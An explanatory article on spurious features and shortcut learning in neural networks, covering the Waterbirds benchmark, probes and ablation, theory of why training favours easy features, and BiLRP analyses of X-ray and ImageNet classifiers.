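# Spurious features in neural network representations, and how training can favour domain concepts

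## What it means for a network to rely on a spurious feature

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match the correct answers, or labels, for a collection of examples. It does not specify which properties of an example the network should use. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and networks often rely on such features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) collects cases from several fields. Some image classifiers relied on a photographer's tag, and pneumonia detectors relied on signs of which hospital had taken the X-ray. Models in sheet-metal manufacturing predicted product quality from the speed of production, when they should have used the forces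 applied to the metal. Force is a domain concept here, meaning a property that is relevant to the task according to experts or the known laws of the field.

The standard small example is an image dataset with the name Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes; the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The task is to name the kind of bird. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for finding such groups automatically, gives the full counts:

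| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

Suppose a rule uses only the background, and labels an image "waterbird" if it shows water and "landbird" if it shows land. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%) and the other 240 wrong. In the test set, which is held back to check the trained network, Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird both backgrounds equally often, so the rule gets only 2,897 of 5,794 images right (50%). Labelling every test image "landbird" would get 78% right.

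### Core features, shortcuts and groups

The bird is the core feature of this task, meaning a property of the input that determines the right answer wherever the model is used. The background is the spurious feature. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature in place of the core feature, and the background rule is a clear example. The spurious feature agrees with the right answer in the majority groups (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) and disagrees with it in the minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land).

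With 95% of the training images in the majority groups, average accuracy on similar images says little about the rest. Researchers therefore usually report worst-group accuracy as well. In the notation of this example, the definition that Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give comes to

W(f) = min over g in G of A(f, g)

Here f is the model, G is the set of groups, and each group g pairs a label with a value of the spurious feature. A(f, g) is the share of test images in group g that f labels correctly. For the background rule, the four values of A are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so W is 0.

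A trained network usually falls somewhere between that rule and a perfect one. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on a large general set of photographs, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds, which means they trained it further on that smaller, more specific dataset. The fine-tuned network labelled every training image correctly, including the 240 in the minority groups, but on test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. This gap was not visible in the training accuracy, even when split by group.

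The average can stay that high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network that misclassifies 40% of them loses only about half a percentage point of average accuracy.

Reliance, the degree to which a network's output depends on a feature, varies with how the network is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the training images, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what a classifier using only the background would score. The average differed from the fully trained network's by 3.5 points, and the worst-group score by more than 50. Worst-group scores also differ between papers. *ExMap* reports 76.8% for standard training on Waterbirds, so a single score reflects the training settings as much as the data.

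### Representations and the tools for reading them

Accuracy describes a network from the outside. Between the image and the answer, a network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input, and the numbers in it are activations. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for a picture. Suppose, with made-up values, that the last layer before the answer computes two activations, a and b:

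| Image | Representation (a, b) | 2a + b | 2b − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | (5, 3) | 13 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Waterbird on water | (4, 5) | 13 | 6 |

Inputs whose representations lie close together form a grouping. The landbird on land lies 2.2 units from the waterbird on land but 4.5 from the landbird on water. Sorting these four points into two clusters by distance separates them by background, with one bird of each kind in each cluster.

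A **concept direction** is a direction in activation space along which a concept varies. Changing the background from land to water moves a representation by (4, 2), whichever bird is in the picture, while changing a landbird to a waterbird moves it by (−1, 2). In a real network, the shift differs from image to image and researchers have to estimate the direction, for instance by subtracting the average representation of images without the concept from the average of images with it.

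A **linear probe** is a linear model trained to predict a feature from a representation, using a weighted sum and a threshold. The last two columns of the table are probes. The sum 2a + b is 3 on land and 13 on water, so a threshold of 8 identifies the background without error. The sum 2b − a is 1 for landbirds and 6 for waterbirds, so a threshold of 3.5 identifies the type of bird. Researchers fit a probe after training the network and leave the network's weights unchanged.

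**Ablation** removes a component or direction from a network's activations to see how the output changes. The crude version sets one activation, say a, to zero. A more selective version subtracts from each representation the part that lies along a concept direction. Doing this with the background direction puts both landbirds at (−0.2, 0.4) and both waterbirds at (−1.2, 2.4). This makes the two backgrounds indistinguishable but leaves the two kinds of bird as far apart as before.

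A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the original network's activations as a sum of features from a large learned set. It is called "sparse" because only a few of these features are active for any one input. For the waterbird on water, the sum could be (4, 5) = (1, 1) + (4, 2) + (−1, 2), where the terms are a constant part, a "water background" feature and a "waterbird" feature. The features come without names, and people work out afterwards what each one responds to. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that a feature may not matter to what the original network does, even if the feature is readable and the reconstruction is faithful.

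### Present, encoded and used

The claim that a network "has learned the background" can mean three different things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Saying that a network relies on a spurious feature can mean that the feature is present in the data and correlates with the label. This is a claim about the dataset, and it would hold even if no network had been trained. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two sources of spurious correlation. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset; for example, waterbirds spend more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations come from the way people collected the examples, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Better sampling from the same world would remove the signature's correlation with the label, but not the water's.

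Reliance can also mean that the network encodes the feature, so that it can be read from a representation. The usual evidence is a successful linear probe. Or reliance can mean that the network uses the feature, so that changing it in the representation changes the output.

The made-up network shows that a network can encode a feature without using it. Suppose its final step computes 2a + b and answers "waterbird" whenever the sum is above 8. It then follows the background rule exactly and gets both minority groups wrong. Its activations still encode the kind of bird perfectly, since the probe 2b − a reads it without error. Removing the bird direction from the activations leaves 2a + b unchanged at 3 or 13, so the network does not use the kind of bird. Removing the background direction makes the sum 0 for all four images, so the network always answers "landbird".

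Real networks can look much like this. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. When they tested the same network on birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. So the first network had encoded the birds nearly as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds, and most of its errors on ordinary images came from the background's effect on the output.

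They repeated the experiment with no minority images in training. Judging by the bird or by the background then fit the data equally well, so the outcome depended on the method's inductive bias, which is the kind of solution a learning method tends to reach when several fit the data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images and stayed at 94% on grey ones. Changing the background alters the input, and the activations change only as a result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network as a whole uses the background, but it does not show which layer does so.

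A starker case from Kirichenko and colleagues uses images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. The garment was the core feature, and the digit matched the label in every training image. The trained network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a linear probe on its activations still distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy.

The best-known test of whether a subject relies on a cue was done on Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans effect" for models that make correct predictions "based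 on the 'wrong' features", in the words of *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020). Standard validation misses the effect because the validation data usually contain the same cue.

Philosophers and neuroscientists also distinguish information that is present in a system from information the system uses. *Use and usability* (2026) sorts meanings of "representation" into mere information, potential for use, and actual use, and adds that a state an observer can decode may have no effect within the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that researchers should remove or change the information and check whether later computations change as expected. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts how often a probe can read each of 63 features of brain recordings and how often erasing the feature makes a difference.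 Activations can also affect the output even though a probe finds little in them, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in networks that count objects.

### Spurious for which task, and where

Whether a feature that a network uses is spurious depends on the task, so none of these tests can determine it. The same pictures, with the same correlations, could be used to identify a bird or to predict its habitat. The background is spurious for the first task, but Steinmann and colleagues observe that for the second it would be the relevant feature, and the bird's own traits would be spurious.

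Definitions differ on whether the strength of the correlation matters. Ye and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that does not predict the label and that occurs with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can hold without exception in a dataset and still be spurious. The Waterbirds variant without minority images supports their view. Each background there occurs with exactly one label, so on a strict reading of Ye and colleagues' definition the dataset contains no spurious correlation, yet it produced the network that relied most heavily on the background.

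Statisticians have a simpler criterion, under which a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning papers seldom apply it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that used a causal definition. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it would not generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was not what a human would rely on (18%), and some papers gave several of these reasons. A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria but not by another. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might still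 do reasonably well on new data.

Whether a correlation generalises depends in turn on where the model will be used. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, say such correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Bell and Wang argue, in effect, however, that authors rarely specify which shift they mean, and that no correlation survives every conceivable one. A rule that classifies birds by their background might work tolerably in a bird counter fixed above a lake, where nearly every visitor is a waterbird, but would fail on photographs from zoos. The Waterbirds test set has a particular shift built in, since half of its gulls and ducks appear in a forest.

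## Why training picks up easy features first

On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' network learned to use the background first, then partly learned to use the birds. Researchers have seen this order in many tasks and have proposed several explanations. The most complete one covers a much smaller problem than classifying bird photographs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved which of two features a two-layer network learns first, how fast it learns that feature, and what happens to the other.

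### One easy feature and one hard one

Each input is a list of d numbers, x1 to xd, and every number is either +1 or −1. The label is y = −x1·x2, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This function is known as exclusive-or, or XOR. The core feature is the combination of x1 and x2, and neither number is any use without the other. The spurious feature is x3, which equals y in a share 1 − λ of the examples (the majority) and −y in the remaining share λ (the minority). All the other numbers are noise. With λ = 0.1, the four equally common combinations of x1 and x2 look like this:

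| x1 | x2 | Label y | y·x1 | y·x2 | y·x3, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The 0.8 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1).

These averages determine how the weights of a linear model first change in training. Gradient descent changes each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. While the weights are still tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, and the change in the weight for x1 is proportional to the average of y·x1. The same holds for x2 and x3. The average is 0.8 for x3 and zero for the other two, so at first only the weight for x3 grows.

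LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has a layer of neurons between its input and output, which makes XOR learnable. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input, replaces it with zero if it is negative (a step called ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight, a. The network's answer is the sign of the average over its neurons. A neuron is inactive on about half of the inputs, so the push on its x3 weight is about half of 0.8, or 0.4·a. The weights for x1 and x2 also get a push, but only from inputs where x1 and x2 decide whether the neuron is active, and these are rare when d is large. This makes the initial push towards XOR smaller than the push towards x3 by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. XOR also requires at least four neurons, whereas two are enough to copy x3.

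### Three phases of training

The paper illustrates the theory with a run in which d = 100 and λ = 0.1. The network has ten neurons, and each step of training uses a fresh batch of 5,000 examples. (Gradient descent on random batches is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.)

The first phase is very short. A neuron's output weight, a, and its x3 weight start with random signs, which may differ. Training pushes the x3 weight towards the sign of a. In the run, some x3 weights shrink to zero and then grow with the opposite sign. By the end of the phase, the two signs match in every neuron.

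After that, increasing a strengthens the push on the x3 weight and vice versa, so both weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow by a similar factor in this phase, and nothing slows them yet, but they start much smaller. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is x3 on nearly every input.

The last phase takes up most of the training. The push that an example exerts depends on how wrong the network still is about it, and by now the network is right about the majority. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, for small λ, majority examples all have a margin (the output times the label) of about +γ, and minority examples have one of about −γ. The net push on the x3 weight is then proportional to

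(1 − λ)·s(−γ) − λ·s(γ), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

For λ = 0.1 this works out as follows:

| Margin γ | Push from the majority | Counter-push from the minority | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.073 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.088 | 0.019 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

Growth of the spurious weight slows sharply as γ increases. Growth of the XOR weights slows even more, because the majority examples have little error left to drive it and because the large x3 weight now determines whether a neuron is active, with x1 and x2 rarely affecting the outcome. This suppression of the XOR weights strengthens exponentially with γ.

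By the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, with probability tending to 1. This happens even though the network is trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if x3 were absent, a number that Margalit Glasgow established in 2024.

The theorem requires small initial weights, a learning rate within certain bounds, large batches and a wide network. The width must exceed the fifth power of log d, which is above 2,000 at d = 100, so the ten-neuron run illustrates the theorem but doesn't meet its conditions. The most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d. This means the minority's share has to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, so a fixed 5%, as in Waterbirds, falls outside the theorem. But only the last phase needs this condition, and the proof that x3 takes over early also holds for a fixed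 λ.

### When exceptions to the shortcut stay common

The table of pushes suggests that if λ stays fixed, the margin grows past the point where the two pushes balance. The minority's push should then be larger, so the x3 weight starts to shrink and suppresses XOR less. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger λ, several neurons learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classifies both groups correctly.

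The authors call this evidence preliminary. They have a formula only for an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share. The rate is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01, so XOR grows about four times more slowly when the minority's share is ten times smaller.

In these simulations, the network keeps the spurious feature even after it has learned XOR. Its neurons also split into separate subnetworks, where neurons with large XOR weights have small x3 weights, and vice versa. Both effects matter for later attempts at repair. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already observed them in *Complexity Matters*, using networks trained on pairs of Boolean functions in which the spurious function was less complex.

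Retraining only a network's last layer can work if the network has learned both features and merely weights them badly. The separate subnetworks support that assumption when exceptions to the shortcut are reasonably common. When exceptions are very rare, the theorem is evidence against it, because the XOR weights hardly grow and a new last layer would have little of the XOR feature to use. Just Train Twice uses an early version of the network to find minority examples, so it needs the network to learn the shortcut first. The theory supports this whether exceptions are common or very rare. It also implies that the early version can be saved too soon, because until the network relies on x3, its errors may not fall on the minority.

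Batch size and noise may also affect which subnetwork dominates. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour mostly agrees with the label. The networks learned colour quickly and digit shape later. Adding random noise to the images increased their reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches reduced that reliance, an effect LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem doesn't cover because it requires large batches. Li and colleagues explain their results by treating examples as players in a game, each reinforcing either a core or a shortcut subnetwork. But they assume that both subnetworks exist early in training, and the core subnetwork fails to form in the XOR task when exceptions are very rare.

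### What makes a feature easy

In the XOR task it is obvious which feature is easier, but real features have no given ranking by difficulty, and researchers disagree about what such a ranking should measure.

The most familiar proposal is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules even when complex ones would fit as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands. In one dataset, any one of 50 coordinates was enough to predict every label, but the first needed only one piece while each of the others needed four. The trained networks used only the first, even when noise limited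 it to 95% accuracy and the others still allowed 100%.

An image version, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck, and either half is enough to determine the label. To test which half a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits lowered the network's AUC (a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) to 0.5, while replacing the photographs left it at 1.00. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs, got the networks to use the photographs.

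This is strong evidence that the networks don't use the vehicles, but they may still have encoded them, as Kirichenko and colleagues' network encoded coats and dresses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a spectral method that produces networks that do respond to the photographs, so the neglect is not inevitable.

Researchers don't agree on what "simple" means, which is a harder problem for the simplicity account. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, such as how fast a function oscillates and how much it varies over its inputs.

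Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits. A rule's total is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on the training data. Suppose, with made-up values, that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, which takes about 0.29 bits per example to correct. A core rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes no mistakes. The shortcut has the smaller total until there are about 3,500 examples, after which the core rule does. On this account, more data should move a network from the shortcut to the core feature, and Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the same path as an ideal compressor. But if the shortcut makes no mistakes on the training data, it needs no correction bits, and no amount of data will move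 the network to the core feature.

#### Predictive versus available

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Other accounts tend to merge the two. They generated data from two hidden values, one core and one shortcut, and embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers. Multiplying a hidden value by a larger factor made it more available without changing how well it predicted the label. The core value was always 90% predictive, and the shortcut was never more predictive than that.

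Some use of the shortcut is optimal in this set-up because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the trained network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. A shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature induced a bias, which increased with network depth. Linear networks showed much less bias than ReLU networks.

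The same held for images. In pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one of the two features, ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the background influenced the network more than its predictivity justified. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background or dropping its colour all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. This suggests that one reason backgrounds are such common shortcuts is that they cover most of the picture.

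Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide two-layer networks, in which the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ increases with predictivity. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut that is 85% predictive than to a core feature that is 90% predictive once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because the proof uses several approximations and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative.

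*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a linear toy model. The core feature has strength βc and always matches the label, while the spurious feature has strength βs and matches it in a share α of examples. The averages that drive early training are βc for the core feature and βs·(2α − 1) for the spurious one. With α = 0.95, the model at first learns the spurious feature faster if it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. But the core feature fits every example, so a linear model trained for long enough ends up relying on it. This is compatible with the low bias Hermann and colleagues found in linear networks, because they measured reliance after training.

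Predictivity and availability may not be independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in a trained model, rather than by how the data were built, and found that it rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the label. The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) used images of handwritten digits in which a single pixel revealed the label. Plain SGD did better than Muon, a newer optimiser, when the pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright. The proposed explanation is that SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, whereas Muon learns both at once.

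### Why the second feature fails to catch up

Training often ends before the network has learned the hard feature, and the easy feature's early lead does not explain why. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one possible reason, which is that frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones. Once a network correctly and confidently classifies an example using one feature, the usual cross-entropy loss on that example is almost zero, and so is its gradient. The example then contributes almost nothing to learning its other features.

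In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network, whose output is linear in its weights, when two features have unequal strength and their learning is coupled. They illustrate it with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can get every training position right by following the arrows, and training then does not push it to learn chess, even though the games in the book contain all it would need.

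If this account is right, limiting the network's confidence should let the second feature grow. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalising large outputs. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and deliberate label errors limit a network that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test set, and training with the penalty scored 68.4%. The penalised network still followed colour when given colour alone, and did as badly as the standard one (9.4%), but it was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. These results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the method, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions.

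The last phase of the XOR analysis closely resembles starvation, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that it occurs in a network that is not linear in its weights. They add that starvation lasts only while minority examples are too few to matter, because these examples keep their full error while the shortcut dominates.

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature remains predictive at test time, because neglecting the weaker features protects the network from overfitting to accidents of the training data.

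### Features with no link to the label

All of these accounts start from a feature that predicts the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also learn features that do not predict the label, and can fail because of them. The definition of spurious features used so far does not cover these.

The mechanism depends on ReLU, because only the examples that activate a neuron change its weights, and during training each neuron becomes active mainly for one class. Suppose a background feature has an average value of 0.5 in both classes, and a neuron is active on 90% of one class and 10% of the other. The first class pushes the neuron's weight on that feature up in proportion to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the second pushes it down in proportion to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weight grows, even though the feature has the same average in both classes. In a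 linear network, every example changes the weights, so the two pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved both results for two-layer networks. In the ReLU network, error goes to zero on data like the training data but stays large when the background features shift.

The proof assumes a severe shift, with background values between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 at test. The evidence from larger networks is indirect. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP, a large image model that copes well with unfamiliar kinds of images. The copies nearly matched CLIP on familiar images, but on variants of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between CLIP and ordinary networks. Spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should have affected CLIP and the copies about equally, so the researchers looked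 for the cause of the remaining gap in training itself. That reasoning seems right as far as it goes, but a copy that matches CLIP on the training images could differ from it elsewhere for many reasons, and the experiment does not isolate contamination as the cause.

If contamination is common in practice, balancing the groups in the training data will often not help, because balancing works by removing a correlation between background and label, and in these cases there is no such correlation.

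### From small networks to large ones

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers two-layer networks with Boolean inputs, one core feature and one spurious feature. Real datasets can contain several shortcuts. In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that this imbalance acted as a second shortcut alongside the background.

The network in the proof is also trained on each example only once, so it cannot memorise any. Sagawa and colleagues' network went through its images many times and fitted even the minority ones, but it did not learn to classify new minority images reliably. In the XOR task, the persistent error on minority examples eventually pushes the network towards the core feature. A large network can instead remove that error by memorising the examples, a case the theory does not cover.

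The proofs also begin from small random weights, whereas researchers often fine-tune image classifiers that are already trained. From the XOR theorem, one would expect a network trained with no minority images to learn very little of the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues' network could still recognise birds against a grey background after such training, probably because it started from pretrained weights.

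The evidence for language models is mostly about the order in which they learn features. *Position* (2026) gathers findings that their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words and that a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent words forms early. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified version of attention, the component that lets these models combine information across a text, and finds that it learns one feature at a time, strongest first. Language models go on to learn much more than word pairs, so the finished model may not rely on the features it learned first. *Position* also raises the possibility that the bias is towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, and that these patterns also tend to be simple. Separating the effect of frequency from that of simplicity would require patterns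 that are simple but rare, or complex but common.

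## How spurious features shape the groupings inside a network

A network trained without labels can group its inputs by a feature that is spurious for some later task, even though it cannot learn which features predict the labels. Developers use many such networks as foundation models, and other people train small classifiers on their representations for many different tasks. A flaw in the grouping can then pass into all of those classifiers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, asked why such networks place two given images close together. Their preprint has since appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work.

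### How BiLRP divides up a similarity

Kauffmann and colleagues measure the similarity of two images, x and x′, by the dot product of their representations. This multiplies each activation for one image by the same activation for the other and adds up the results:

y = Φ1(x)·Φ1(x′) + Φ2(x)·Φ2(x′) + …

Here Φk(x) is the k-th activation in the representation of x. Their method, BiLRP, divides y among pairs of input features, one from each image.

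It extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single number that a network has computed. LRP starts from that number and works backwards one layer at a time. At each step it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. When it reaches the input, the shares form a heatmap over the pixels. BiLRP does the same with pairs of neurons. If the pair (k, k′) has the share R(k, k′), and z(j, k) is what neuron j contributed to neuron k, then a pair (j, j′) in the layer below receives

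R(j, j′) = sum over k, k′ of [ z(j, k)·z(j′, k′) / sum over all j, j′ of z(j, k)·z(j′, k′) ] · R(k, k′).

The same result can be computed with less computation by running LRP once on each image for each activation, multiplying every entry of one heatmap by every entry of the other, and adding up the products over all activations. An image has far too many pixels for a readable list of pairs, so the researchers sum the products over patches and draw lines between the patches that matter most.

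The made-up network with two activations shows what comes out. It represents the landbird on water as (5, 3) and the waterbird on water as (4, 5), so their similarity is 5 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 35. Suppose LRP assigns (4, 2) to the water in each picture, which leaves (1, 1) for the landbird and (0, 3) for the waterbird:

| Region in first image | Region in second image | From a | From b | Share of similarity |
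|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Water | Waterbird | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Landbird | Water | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Landbird | Waterbird | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 20 | 15 | 35 |

More than half of the similarity comes from water matched with water, and less than a tenth from the two birds.

### Text on X-rays

In their main medical case, Kauffmann and colleagues simulate an early stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of patients with the disease existed. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from one hospital, all negative, with 535 from an online collection with many sources, 342 of them positive. To represent the images, they used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They count learning from captions as unsupervised because nobody labels the images for a task. They then trained a linear classifier on the representations to detect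 COVID-19.

In the preprint, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans) was 88.6%. It got every test scan from the hospital right, but all of those were negative, so recognising the source was enough to classify them. On the mixed-source scans, balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. A diagnostic tool with a false-positive rate near 40% would be useless, though this estimate is imprecise because the test set had only 25 negative mixed-source cases.

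BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of positive scans to text-like annotations on the images. The classifier therefore relies on these annotations too, because its output is a weighted sum of a new scan's similarities to the training scans. Heatmaps of the classifier showed that it also used annotations for negative scans, mostly marks in the upper right corner. Negative scans from the online collection have different marks from the hospital's, which would explain why the classifier so often classified them as positive.

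BiLRP has the advantage here of highlighting the text without any information about where the scans came from. But the researchers did not erase the text and measure how the predictions changed. To show that the network uses the text, they rely on heatmaps for selected images and the pattern of errors, which are weaker evidence than an intervention would give.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

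They did intervene in a second set of experiments, on photographs from ImageNet. They took eight classes of truck and sixteen of fish, and trained linear classifiers on the representations of four networks, all of them versions of ResNet-50. CLIP had learned to match images with captions from the internet. SimCLR and Barlow Twins had learned to match two altered versions of the same image, and the fourth network had learned from ordinary labels. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

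| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Many of the garbage-truck photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner. BiLRP indicated that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar because of this logo, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins did so because of the truck. When the researchers put a similar logo on every test image, CLIP lost 4.5 points and the other networks lost less than one. "Garbage truck" accounted for 55.1% of CLIP's errors on these images and for less than 15% of the other networks' errors. This is good evidence that the classifier built on CLIP uses the logo.

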